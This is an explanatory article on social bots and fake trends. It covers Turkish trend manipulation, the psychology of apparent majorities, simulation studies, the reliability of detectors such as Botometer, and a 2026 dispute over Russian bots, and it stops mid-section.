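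Many of the other accounts evidently belonged to real people. Of 1,031 active accounts the researchers sampled, 486 had original, recent and coherent posts. Some owners supported the Turkish opposition, and operators had used dozens of their accounts to post and then delete a slogan declaring love for President Erdoğan.

Elmas and colleagues searched a 1% sample of all tweets and found 19,485 keywords that operators had promoted in this way between June 2015 and September 2019, using more than 108,000 accounts. In at least 90% of the cases they could examine closely, the attack had created the trend rather than boosted an existing one. Promoted keywords typically reached the trends list in about five minutes, compared with 63 minutes for other trends, and most entered in the top five. In the summer of 2019, they made up 47% of Turkey's daily top five and about 20% of the worldwide top ten.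 That period included the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, so it may not have been typical, but the 1% sample will also have missed some attacks.

A small number of accounts can make a view look popular. In February 2023, 200 bots all posted within a single minute a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, and it reached first place in Twitter's trends in Turkey and eighth place worldwide (Elmas 2023, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*).

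The researchers reported the method to Twitter in July 2019. The company removed or disabled the accounts in bulk several times, but the operators replaced them from stocks of older ones. The share of Turkey's top five trends that were fake fell to 21% in 2020 and 10% in March 2022, then rose to 20% by that November. The attacks were still going on in April 2023, just before a national election.

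Elmas and colleagues classed about a third of the 6,566 promoted keywords that trended in 2019 as illicit advertising, mainly for betting sites. Another 19% were appeals to the government, such as demands for jobs for food engineers, and only 12% were party politics. The same group of accounts often promoted rival parties. One group pushed 80 slogans for the governing party and 80 for its main opponent, so the operators were evidently selling a service.

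### What happened after the slogans trended

Reaching the trending list did not guarantee attention. One promoted hashtag advertised a café in Samsun, and only the bots used it. Others caught on, including one meaning "Syrians Get Out", which operators pushed onto the list in September 2018. The reactions were mostly negative and made the hashtag a national controversy, which newspapers and academics discussed for years.

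Several of those academics mistook the hashtag for a spontaneous expression of public feeling. One study said users had started it because they feared a new wave of migration. Elmas counts at least five studies that made the mistake. It was hard to avoid, because researchers who collect tweets after the event get only those that still exist, and the operators had deleted the ones that started the trend. The studies were wrong about where the hashtag came from, though their conclusions about the later posts by real people may still hold.

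During the 2019 Istanbul election, politicians and journalists helped spread a slogan promoted by pro-government groups. The slogan, "Because They Stole", accused the opposition of stealing votes. Binali Yıldırım, the governing party's candidate, joined the campaign, and parts of the Turkish press presented it as a grassroots movement. Yıldırım later called it "an operation to create a perception". His opponent, Ekrem İmamoğlu, won the rerun.

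Elmas and colleagues are cautious about how much this mattered, because they could measure which keywords trended but not how many people read them, and retweets and likes can themselves be manipulated. Their best evidence of public attention is that the slogans also appeared in newspapers and on discussion sites that the bots did not control.

American newspapers made a similar error with individual accounts. In *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Lukito, Suk and colleagues searched US news articles for tweets by the Internet Research Agency's invented Americans. Most of the tweets they found were used as vox populi, quotes from ordinary people that illustrate public opinion. They counted a tweet as vox populi if the article quoted it for its opinion, treated its author as an everyday user and grouped it with other tweets to represent public sentiment.

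Trolls benefit when reporters quote social media posts as public reaction to an event. Reporters want short, vivid opinions from unknown people and have little time to check that each person exists. The printed quotation removes most clues that an account is fake, since readers see one sentence and a name and can't look at the account's history. The account also doesn't need many followers, because the newspaper supplies the audience. Lukito and colleagues studied what journalists printed, but not whether it changed readers' minds.

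### Why apparent agreement sways people

People often judge a claim partly by how many others accept it, which psychologists call social proof. This is sensible when the others are real and have made up their own minds. If a hundred people independently recommend a restaurant, it is probably good. A hundred recommendations from one operator are no better evidence than a single recommendation, but they look like they came from a hundred independent people.

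In the best-known experiment on this, described in *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site an artificial up or down vote at the start and left the others alone. MIT News reports that the study covered 101,281 comments over five months and that the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons. Because the comments were chosen at random, better writing can't explain the difference in their later scores.

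A fake positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average, but users tended to correct fake negative votes. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings affect later ones. If this difference holds elsewhere, a bot operator who wants to hurt a company should do more damage by upvoting complaints than by downvoting praise.

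The experiment measured votes on comments, which take almost no effort and don't commit the voter to anything. It doesn't show that a false vote changes what someone believes about immigration or a product. Readers who see thousands of suspicious likes may also react differently from those who see a single extra vote.

The shape of a network can mislead people about how common a view is, even if nobody lies. Imagine 100 people, of whom five popular ones support a ban on cars in the city centre. Each of the other 95 follows five accounts, three of which belong to supporters of the ban. To each of them, support looks like 60%, when it is actually 5%. Network researchers call this the majority illusion. Because people judge opinion from the accounts they see, an operator would rather win over one popular account than add a hundred obscure ones.

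Such misjudgements can reinforce themselves. According to the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people fear isolation and constantly check which opinions are safe to express. Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* explains that those who feel outnumbered speak less. The majority then looks larger than it is, which makes others in the minority less willing to speak.

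A small example shows how bots could start the process. Suppose 50 people support a proposal, 50 oppose it, and all of them say so. An operator adds four bots that support it, which reduces the opponents' share of the voices from 50% to 48%. If ten opponents speak only when at least 49% of the voices agree with them, they fall silent, and the share drops to 43%. If ten more need at least 45%, they fall silent too, leaving 30 opponents against 54 apparent supporters. The proposal now seems to have the support of almost two thirds of people, although nobody has changed their mind.

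The result depends entirely on the thresholds. If every opponent were willing to speak with 40% agreement, the four bots would have achieved nothing.

Sokolova writes in *Bots On Russian Social Media* that bots and trolls in Russia are few compared with ordinary users, but are active, aggressive and united, which lets them take over discussions and distort users' sense of what most Russians think. Ulrike Klinger, a researcher quoted by Freie Universität Berlin, is more cautious. She says bots can "at least potentially" fake majorities, and warns journalists and politicians against relying on like counts.

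### How small a share of bots could be enough

Releasing thousands of bots into a real election to study their effects would be unethical, so researchers use simulations. In an agent-based model, a computer calculates the collective result of many simulated people each following simple rules. Such a model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, and which assumptions the outcome depends on, but it can't show that real people follow those rules or that bots decided any actual debate.

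One model applies the spiral of silence to a social network, with rules for individual behaviour taken from empirical research. In the simulations, the network settled on a consensus, and the best-connected participant determined which one 60–70% of the time. When bots were added to a highly polarised network, making up only 2–4% of the participants could be enough for them to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on where they sat and how densely people were connected.

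Without bots, two equal sides should each win about half the time, so winning two times out of three is a moderate improvement on chance. It is still a lot for such a small share of accounts. The result also depends heavily on the bots' central position, which real bots with few human followers may not be able to get. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021) used another spiral-of-silence model in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* to study how the links between communities affect who falls silent.

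Truong and colleagues instead study how far fake accounts can lower the quality of what people see. Their model uses 10,006 real Twitter accounts from June 2017 and the connections between them. All had shared news links, including at least one from a low-quality source. The model adds about 500 fake accounts that post only worthless content. At each step, a simulated user is equally likely to write a new post or reshare one of the 15 most recent posts in their feed. The chance of resharing a particular post is proportional to its appeal multiplied by its recency and the number of times the user's friends have shared it. A post that friends have shared four times is therefore four times as likely to be reshared as an equally recent and appealing post that they have shared once.

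The fake accounts use three tactics. Infiltration means getting real users to follow them. Flooding means sharing the same post up to 64 times, so that it seems to get more engagement. Deception means making worthless posts as appealing as possible.

| Tactic | Average quality of feeds, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Each user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Below 50% |
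| 64-fold flooding, with a 1% chance of following | Below 70% |
| Maximum appeal, with a 1% chance of following | About 70% |
| All three at full strength | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm. However, a 10% chance that a user follows any given fake account is a lot of infiltration. With 500 fake accounts, the average user follows 50 of them along with about 180 real ones, and each fake account has about 1,000 real followers. At 1%, the average user follows only five fake accounts. The comparison between tactics is also uneven, because the runs that tested flooding and deception started from the lower level of infiltration.

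In the same model, fake accounts lowered average quality less when they concentrated on influential users than when they attracted followers at random. Each feed held only 15 posts, so influential users' feeds soon filled with junk while everyone else's stayed fairly clean. Because the targeted users were worse off, the average is the wrong measure for an operator who cares about one group, such as the voters in a single district or a company's customers.

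The model leaves out personalised recommendations of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which now fill much of many feeds. It also assumes that all real users choose posts by the same rule and that nobody unfollows anyone. Its output is the quality of posts, so it can't show whether a fake majority changes opinions. Truong and colleagues leave to future research whether well-placed accounts could change opinions by distorting people's sense of what is popular.

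The results depend on the model's assumptions. An earlier version by Lou and colleagues used an artificial network and assumed that the appeal of genuine posts matched their quality. In that version, quality fell sharply once people followed about 1% of the bots. Below that level, targeting influential users did slightly more damage than targeting users at random. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs built a model of social influence in which bots with little direct reach could be more effective than bots with a lot. Their explanation is that people whom a bot has influenced only slightly stay close enough to their friends' views to keep influencing those friends.

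In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) applied such a model to tweets about six events in the United States, France and Hungary, including the 2016 US presidential debate and the 2018 Hungarian election. They identified likely bots, estimated users' opinions from their posts, and calculated where opinions would settle with and without the bots. A small number of bots shifted opinions noticeably in some networks and made little difference in others, depending on how active the bots were, whom they were connected to and the structure of the network. The researchers calculated these shifts from a model of how people influence each other and did not observe the same users without the bots.

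## How bots are detected and counted, and why the counts disagree

Researchers have to decide which accounts are bots before they can say what bots do to a debate. They can rarely check their answer, because only the operators know which accounts they run. The DARPA challenge of 2015 was an exception, since the organisers knew which accounts in the data were influence bots.

### A contest with a known answer

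The company Pacific Social had logged the 2014 competition for which teams had built the bots, and it knew which team ran each account. According to Subrahmanian and colleagues, it built an imitation of Twitter that replayed these records, with 7,038 accounts, about 4.1 million tweets and weekly snapshots of who followed whom. Six teams then had 28 days to find the 39 bots that supported vaccination, and DARPA didn't tell them how many there were. The teams were IBM, Boston Fusion, Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California (USC), Indiana University and a small company called SentiMetrix.

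A correct guess earned one point and a wrong one cost a quarter of a point. A team that found all the bots also got a point for each day left. Under these rules, a guess was worth making if the team thought it more than 20% likely to be right. Three teams found every bot:

| Team | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiMetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| USC | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
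| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |

Each team calculated dozens of features for every account. USC used 47 and Indiana 98, while SentiMetrix started with 66 and ended with 175. Many concerned timing. A day-long session without a five-minute break and unusually regular gaps between tweets are both strong signs of software. Other features covered wording, profile details (such as a stock photo or a name that looks computer-generated) and the account's position in the network, including how many known bots it followed. The teams also measured opinion. SentiMetrix tracked how each account's attitude to vaccination changed over time, which exposed the bots that had posed as anti-vaccine activists before switching sides.

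DARPA had supplied no labelled examples for training a classifier, so the teams began by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. One kind of clue was a mismatch, such as a photo of an older bearded man on an account called MaryJones17 that mostly discussed college. SentiMetrix found four bots this way, then 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled those four or had links to them. These 29 confirmed bots were enough to train a standard classifier, which found the last ten. USC also started from four bots and reached 25 by similar means.

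SentiMetrix had a head start because it already had SentiBot, a detector built on tweets about the 2014 Indian election. V.S. Subrahmanian, who led the SentiMetrix team, also leads the Northwestern Security & AI Lab, which published *Bot Research*. *Bot Research* reports that on the Indian data, the software by itself ranked a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

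The near-perfect results therefore show what skilled people can do with good software and four weeks. The contest was also easier than real life because a server confirmed after every guess whether it was right, a check that nobody provides on X. A wrong guess lost the team a quarter of a point but still settled whether that account was a bot. The bots also came from a small number of teams, and Indiana's measurements showed two distinct types, each built by a different team.

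The 39 bots were 0.55% of the accounts. If a program had found them all but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 6,999 accounts, its list would also have included 70 accounts that weren't bots. Such false positives are the basic difficulty in counting bots, and the problem gets worse when nobody checks the list.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

The most widely used detector in academic research has been Botometer, which Indiana University developed and first called BotOrNot. A Google Scholar search for the two names in May 2022 returned 1,720 results. Botometer looks at one Twitter account at a time and calculates more than 1,000 features in six groups: profile data, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then compares these features with those of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans.

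The result is a bot score between 0 and 1, which the website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. The score measures how closely the account resembles the labelled bots. To count bots, researchers pick a threshold and call every account above it a bot.

Botometer's scores depend on the labels in its training data, which in 2019 contained 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the largest group of "bots" came from a collection of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, whose collectors never claimed that the accounts were automated. Other labels came from volunteers with their own ideas of what a bot looks like. Some accounts were labelled as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow each other to raise their follower counts.

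### Looking for accounts that are too alike

The second method compares accounts with each other. USC and SentiMetrix relied on it in the DARPA challenge because they expected bots from the same program to be unusually similar. Indiana's data supported this, as two bots' features were much closer to each other than a bot's were to a person's.

If two accounts each share ten articles picked at random from 10,000 in circulation, they will have 0.01 articles in common on average. If eight of their ten articles match, chance is not a plausible explanation. Investigators can apply the same reasoning to accounts that post in the same second, use identical wording, share the same links, or all delete their posts minutes later, as the Turkish trend bots did.

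The method can find accounts that look human when examined one at a time, including those run by people in a troll farm. But it can also flag genuine users, because members of a fan club or readers of the same newsletter share the same links within minutes of each other. It also compares so many pairs of accounts that some will match by chance. The 7,038 accounts in the DARPA data make about 24.8 million pairs, so a coincidence with a one in a million chance would turn up in about 25 of them. This method needs a threshold too, because the analyst has to decide how much similarity is too much.

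Similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination but only weak evidence of automation, so the two methods produce different counts even when both work properly. A bot that resembles no other account will appear only in the count of automated accounts, and twenty sock puppets run by hand may appear only in the count of similar accounts.

### Why the flagged share is not the bot share

Counts from single-account detectors also have an error that anyone can calculate. Let p be the share of accounts that are bots. The detector catches a fraction s of the bots and wrongly flags a fraction f of the people. The share of all accounts that it flags, q, has two parts:

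q = ps + (1 − p)f

A detector's bot count includes both the bots it catches and the people it flags by mistake. If 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people would flag 450 bots and 950 people, giving a count of 1,400 when the true number is 500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| People | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
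| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,400 accounts, or 14% of the total, but only 450 of them, about a third, are bots. Treating every flagged account as a bot would overstate the share of bots almost threefold. The detector would flag 10% of accounts even if none were bots.

Rearranging the equation gives q = f + p(s − f), and so:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%, which is correct. The correction works only if s and f are right for the accounts in question. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of people, the same 14% means that 7.3% are bots. If it wrongly flags 12%, the answer is 2.6%, and at 14% it is zero. An uncertainty of a few points in f is therefore enough to change the estimate from a serious problem to none. A public dispute over Twitter's bot count preceded Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022,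 and the outcome of such disputes can depend on a number that neither side has measured.

### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tried to measure these error rates in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science*. They collected Botometer scores every day for three months in 2019 for 4,134 accounts, which included members of the German parliament and the US Congress, bots, most of which declared themselves to be bots, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. A human could easily have told most of them apart. Kaiser told a German radio station that colleagues kept announcing what percentage of a hashtag's debate came from bots, and that he and Rauchfleisch wanted to question this publicly (Berkman Klein Center, *bot or not*, 2020).

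Botometer gave a random bot a higher bot score than a random American politician 93% of the time. For German politicians and German-language bots, the figure was 76%. These figures don't show how accurate a count would be, because the test data contained a far larger share of bots than a normal platform. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled the accounts to contain 15% bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter, and applied a threshold of 0.76, one of the strictest in the literature. People made up 41% of the accounts above the threshold, and about 80% of the bots scored below it.

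At these rates, Botometer's strict threshold flags about 5% of the accounts, a third of the true share of bots, and two fifths of the flagged accounts belong to humans. A count can also be roughly right by luck, if the number of people wrongly flagged is close to the number of bots missed, so agreement with another estimate is weak evidence that a detector works.

Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, compared with only 0.6% of American politicians.

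Gallwitz and Kreil also examined the accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties on Twitter were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the count in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8%. With the more common threshold of 0.5, they got 67%. There is no sign that the parties' followers had changed that much in the 20 months between the two counts.

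They then examined by hand a regular sample of 109 of the 270,572 accounts that Botometer had flagged, and none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which seems to be enough for a near-maximum score. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Other accounts in the sample had been inactive for years or had automatically posted their owners' progress in a game.

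For the second test, Adam Dunn and his co-authors shared the list of suspected bots from their study of vaccine-critical tweets. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no automation and five were harmless automated accounts, such as one that reposted tweets about green energy. The 116 included the accounts of a paediatrician in California and a trauma surgeon. At least two accounts were on the list because they had reposted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, which contained the word "vaccinations".

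Gallwitz and Kreil conclude from this that Botometer studies have measured only false positives, and that no one has shown a credible example of a malicious social bot. The first claim is close to right for the studies they checked. Two other teams checked accounts by hand and got similar results. One labelled a random sample of 500 accounts that had tweeted about masks and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29. The other found that only one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

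The second claim, a "best guess" of zero bots among the parties' followers, goes further than the evidence. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, being bots. They also examined only flagged accounts and looked for visible traces of automation. A good influence bot leaves few traces, and Botometer might well score it as human. A year later, Yang and Menczer described the fox8 botnet, whose 1,140 accounts posed as people.

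#### What Botometer's defenders answer

Botometer's developers say that researchers have misused the tool. Their practical guide in *Social Bots* warns against splitting accounts into bots and humans with an arbitrary threshold, since bots may mix automated and manual behaviour, and recommends looking at the distribution of scores across a sample instead. It says the best way to get high accuracy is to label a batch of bots and humans in the setting under study and train a new classifier on them. *Out of the Shadows* (2021), a study of Twitter accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous, uses the same defence against Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, arguing that critics test Botometer as a yes-or-no classifier, which its makers don't recommend. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), which Botometer developers co-wrote, blames the contradictory findings partly on biased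 citation and unrealistic expectations.

The defenders are right about what the tool is for, and the advice on labelling is sound. But thresholds were normal practice, even for one of Botometer's creators. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), co-written by Emilio Ferrara, labelled every account scoring above 0.3 a bot. Using the distribution of scores instead doesn't solve the problem. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups of accounts with exactly the same share of bots can have quite different distributions, so researchers can't infer the share from the distribution.

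The developers also suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. They accept that version 4, released in 2020, performs better and resolves some of their criticisms, but not those about languages or the kind of bot it detects.

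The same Botometer score has also meant different things in different versions. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019) reports that, after a recalibration, a cutoff of 0.3 in version 3 was as strict as 0.5 in earlier versions. Botometer offers a separate "complete automation probability", which assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, although the share of bots is what researchers want to measure.

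Gallwitz and Kreil see the same circularity in every threshold, because choosing one amounts to deciding in advance how common bots are. The results in the table largely support their view.

| Accounts | Threshold | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2017 | 0.76 | 9.9% |
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.76 | 51.8% |
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% |
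| US Congress, April 2018 | 0.5 | 47% |
| US Congress, May 2019 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

The members of Congress were real people throughout. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement would not extend to accounts outside that data.

The correction formula can't fix such counts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures for German politicians, combined with those for the self-declared bots, imply that a threshold of 0.76 catches about 10% of bots and wrongly flags nearly 6% of people. Putting Keller and Klinger's 9.9% into the formula with those rates gives about 98% bots, which is absurd. The rates come from politicians and can't be right for ordinary party followers. Because the two rates are only about four points apart, a one-point change in the flagged share also moves the answer by more than twenty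 points.

Checking accounts by hand works better. Researchers can check random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts, weight the share of bots in each sample by the size of its group, and add the results. In the example above, 32% of the flagged 14% and 0.6% of the unflagged 86% are bots, which adds up to 5% of all accounts. The unflagged sample must be large, because at 0.6% a reviewer would have to read about 170 accounts to find one bot.

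Some recent studies have been more careful. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread and respond to fake news, manually checked all 272 of its accounts that scored above 0.4 and excluded none, because the tool produces false positives. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) calculated its results at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 out of 5, in steps of 0.1. But it could score only 66.9% of its 96,836 accounts, because most of the others had vanished or been suspended. Bots are probably overrepresented among suspended accounts, and changing the threshold cannot correct for their absence.

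### Machine-written text and closed data

Large language models remove the duplicate text that exposed older botnets. They also mean that human reviewers can no longer treat a sensible reply to another user as a sign of a person, as Gallwitz and Kreil did.

The best results on this new type of bot come from detectors that combine several kinds of evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses profile data, the output of two programs that estimate whether text came from an AI, and the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies. It compresses that sequence like a computer file, because repetitive behaviour compresses further.

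Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 people. BotSim-24 contains 1,906 simulated bots driven by language models and 1,000 people. TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Of the older detectors, several also did well on Fox8-23, but most failed on BotSim-24. Some labeled nearly every account a bot, and one detected fewer than 10% of the bots.

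Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that TRACE-Bot hardly needs the content of tweets. With only profile data, it matched its full score on fox8 and reached 99% on the simulated bots. Without the AI-text signals, its accuracy fell only to 98.03% on fox8 and rose to 98.45% on the simulated bots.

This could mean that operators are careless about profiles, or that the detector has learned differences that come from how the datasets were collected. The fox8 bots belonged to one operator and often mentioned cryptocurrency in their descriptions, whereas the human accounts came from four older collections. A program that only recognised cryptocurrency profiles would pass this test but fail on a botnet that posed as nurses. Wang and colleagues tested only on English-language Twitter data and did not thoroughly examine traditional bots.

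A detector with a high accuracy score can also overcount bots when they are rare. TRACE-Bot's published results on fox8 imply that it caught 98.7% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the people, in a test where half the accounts were bots. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots, it would flag 2.7% of accounts at the same error rates, and nearly two thirds of those would be people.

In 2023, Twitter, soon to become X, ended free access to the interface through which researchers fetched data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had used it to request data on 4,583 accounts every night for three months, and Gallwitz and Kreil had used it to download the followers of seven parties. Repeating those checks now requires money or X's cooperation. New detectors therefore rely on old collections and simulations, as TRACE-Bot does, which makes it harder to find out how they perform on current bots.

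Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act provides for researchers to get public data from large platforms and, under stricter conditions, internal data. But Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, written for the German research centre CeMAS, reports that the procedures are slow, are designed for specific research projects and often end in refusal. They are therefore of little use when a claim suddenly goes viral.

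### The bots that went quiet in October 2026

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X claimed that Russian bots had stopped posting among supporters of Donald Trump, the British party Reform UK and the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Six of the most shared posts had 6.3 million views between them. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, promoted the theory and that much of the support for it came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant.

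The chart most often cited was genuine. It came from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But this traffic comes mostly from Yandex's search crawler, the program that reads web pages for its search engine, and the crawler stopped because the data centres were down. Cloudflare does not count accounts on X or Facebook, and Holnburger doubts that it could, since social bots imitate people. The same confusion between automated web traffic and social bots is behind the old claim that half of web traffic comes from bots. On 12 October, *Yandex bot traffic drop isn’t a Russian bot farm collapse* (Radauskas, 2026) made the same point about crawling, but a version of the chart with Reform UK's logo beside it still drew 674,000 views.

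A second chart showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it on 11 October, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim the next day. The chart included no platform name or source. According to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a newsletter's ongoing check of the story, Zdechovský later said he should have examined the chart more thoroughly.

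Graphika, a company that maps online communities, reports in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* that it found 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer posts than the 42,040 from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The clearest declines Graphika saw were in Russian-speaking communities, where people may simply have lost their internet services.

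Graphika sells monitoring, and the page invites readers to book a demonstration, so it benefits from showing that only a firm with its data could settle the question. The finding is still credible because it is specific and makes the right comparison, with earlier Sundays. It also agrees with a separate check by LetsData, a disinformation monitor that follows Russia-linked networks directly. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that those networks carried on as usual.

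The Graphika figures rule out the collapse claimed in the viral posts, but not a smaller drop. They cover everyone in the AfD communities, most of whom may be ordinary supporters. If bots wrote 3% of the posts and all of them stopped, the total would fall by 3%, too little to distinguish from normal daily variation. LetsData's approach is better suited to detecting such a drop because it tracks known networks, though it misses undiscovered ones.

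In *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (Deilmann, 2026), the German campaign group Campact, by contrast, uses the episode to argue for a ban on bots that pose as people, while acknowledging that no data link the strikes to silent accounts. Such a ban may be a good idea, but the week's events are not evidence for it.

America 2.0 listed evidence that would change its verdict, including before-and-after counts for known influence accounts, adjusted for normal weekly swings, and a report from X, Meta or another platform tying a decline in a named operation to the outage. By 12 October, it had seen neither.

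## What bots have done in political debate

Researchers have counted bots in Twitter data from dozens of elections and referendums. Most studies use Twitter because it gave researchers cheap access to its posts until 2023, even though most voters in many countries never used it. Nearly all the counts depend on detectors such as Botometer, which often mistake people for bots. The studies are therefore better evidence of how suspected bots behaved than of how many there were.

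### Six studies from the Twitter years

Four of the best-known papers found that bots were numerous or well placed. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Online Discussion*, counted bots in the American campaign. Bastos and Mercea (2017), in *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, looked for them in the debate over Britain's EU referendum. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots*, tracked bots' role in spreading links to unreliable websites. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots Increase Exposure to Negative and Inflammatory Content in Online Social Systems*, studied bots in the debate over Catalonia's independence referendum.

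Two other papers found that bots played a smaller role: *The Spread of True and False News Online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) and *Bots Are Less Central than Verified Accounts during Contentious Political Events* by González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021).

| Study | Data | Test for a bot | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | 20.7 million tweets by 2.8 million accounts, autumn 2016 | BotOrNot score | About 15% of accounts were bots and wrote about a fifth of the tweets |
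| Bastos and Mercea | About 10 million tweets by 795,000 accounts, 2016 | Account disappeared soon after the vote | A botnet of 13,493 accounts |
| Shao and colleagues | 14 million tweets linking to 400,000 articles, 2016–17 | Botometer score above 0.5 | 6% of accounts posted 31% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sites |
| Stella and colleagues | Nearly 4 million posts by almost a million users, 2017 | Machine-learning classifier | Bots targeted influential people on both sides, and sent violent content to supporters of independence |
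| Vosoughi and colleagues | 126,000 chains of retweets of fact-checked stories, 2006–17 | Two detectors | Bots sped up true and false news about equally |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Millions of posts on the Catalan referendum and France's yellow vest protests, plus web-tracking data | Machine-learning classifier | Verified accounts were more visible than bots, and bots more visible than ordinary users |

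Bessi and Ferrara's estimate that bots wrote a fifth of the tweets is an extrapolation. They scored only the 50,000 most active accounts, which wrote about 60% of the tweets, and assumed that the other accounts included the same share of bots. But bots post a lot, so the most active accounts probably include a larger share of them. If all the other accounts had belonged to people, bots would have written only about 12% of the tweets, even if the detector had made no mistakes.

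Bastos and Mercea did not use a bot score. An account that tweets about a referendum and disappears soon afterwards could belong to an operator who deleted it after use, or to someone who quit Twitter or was suspended for abuse. The accounts' behaviour makes Bastos and Mercea's reading, that an operator ran them, more plausible. They set off small and medium-sized bursts of retweets very quickly, and some clusters specialised in retweeting each other while others retweeted ordinary users. Most of what they spread was fiercely partisan rather than invented.

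A 2016 paper by Howard and Kollanyi attributes almost a third of the content about the Brexit referendum to fewer than 1% of the accounts in its sample. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) credits bots with almost a third of all content about the referendum, apparently based on that paper. Some of those accounts were surely automated, but others may have belonged to people who post obsessively.

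### How bots can be both busy and marginal

Shao and colleagues found that bots were especially common among the accounts that shared a low-credibility article in its first few seconds, and that bots mentioned users with many followers, presumably to get a retweet. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that false news travels further than true news because of people, not bots. These results are compatible. If bots added 10% to the reach of every story, true or false, false stories would reach more people, but they would still travel further than true ones only because people prefer to share them.

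The samples also differ. Vosoughi and colleagues studied stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which had usually already attracted attention. Shao and colleagues included every article from a list of unreliable sites, many of which hardly anyone shared. A few bots change the numbers a lot for an article with 20 tweets but very little for one with 20,000.

The two Catalan studies, both of which De Domenico worked on, are also consistent with each other. Stella and colleagues described bots at the edge of the network that aimed messages at well-connected people. González-Bailón and De Domenico measured whose posts got attention, and an account at the edge that tags a famous politician does not become as visible as the politician. Contact between bots and humans can be one-sided. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites one set of Twitter data in which 19% of interactions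 went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. Bots also produced more content than people but were less successful at attracting followers.

Smaller studies point the same way:

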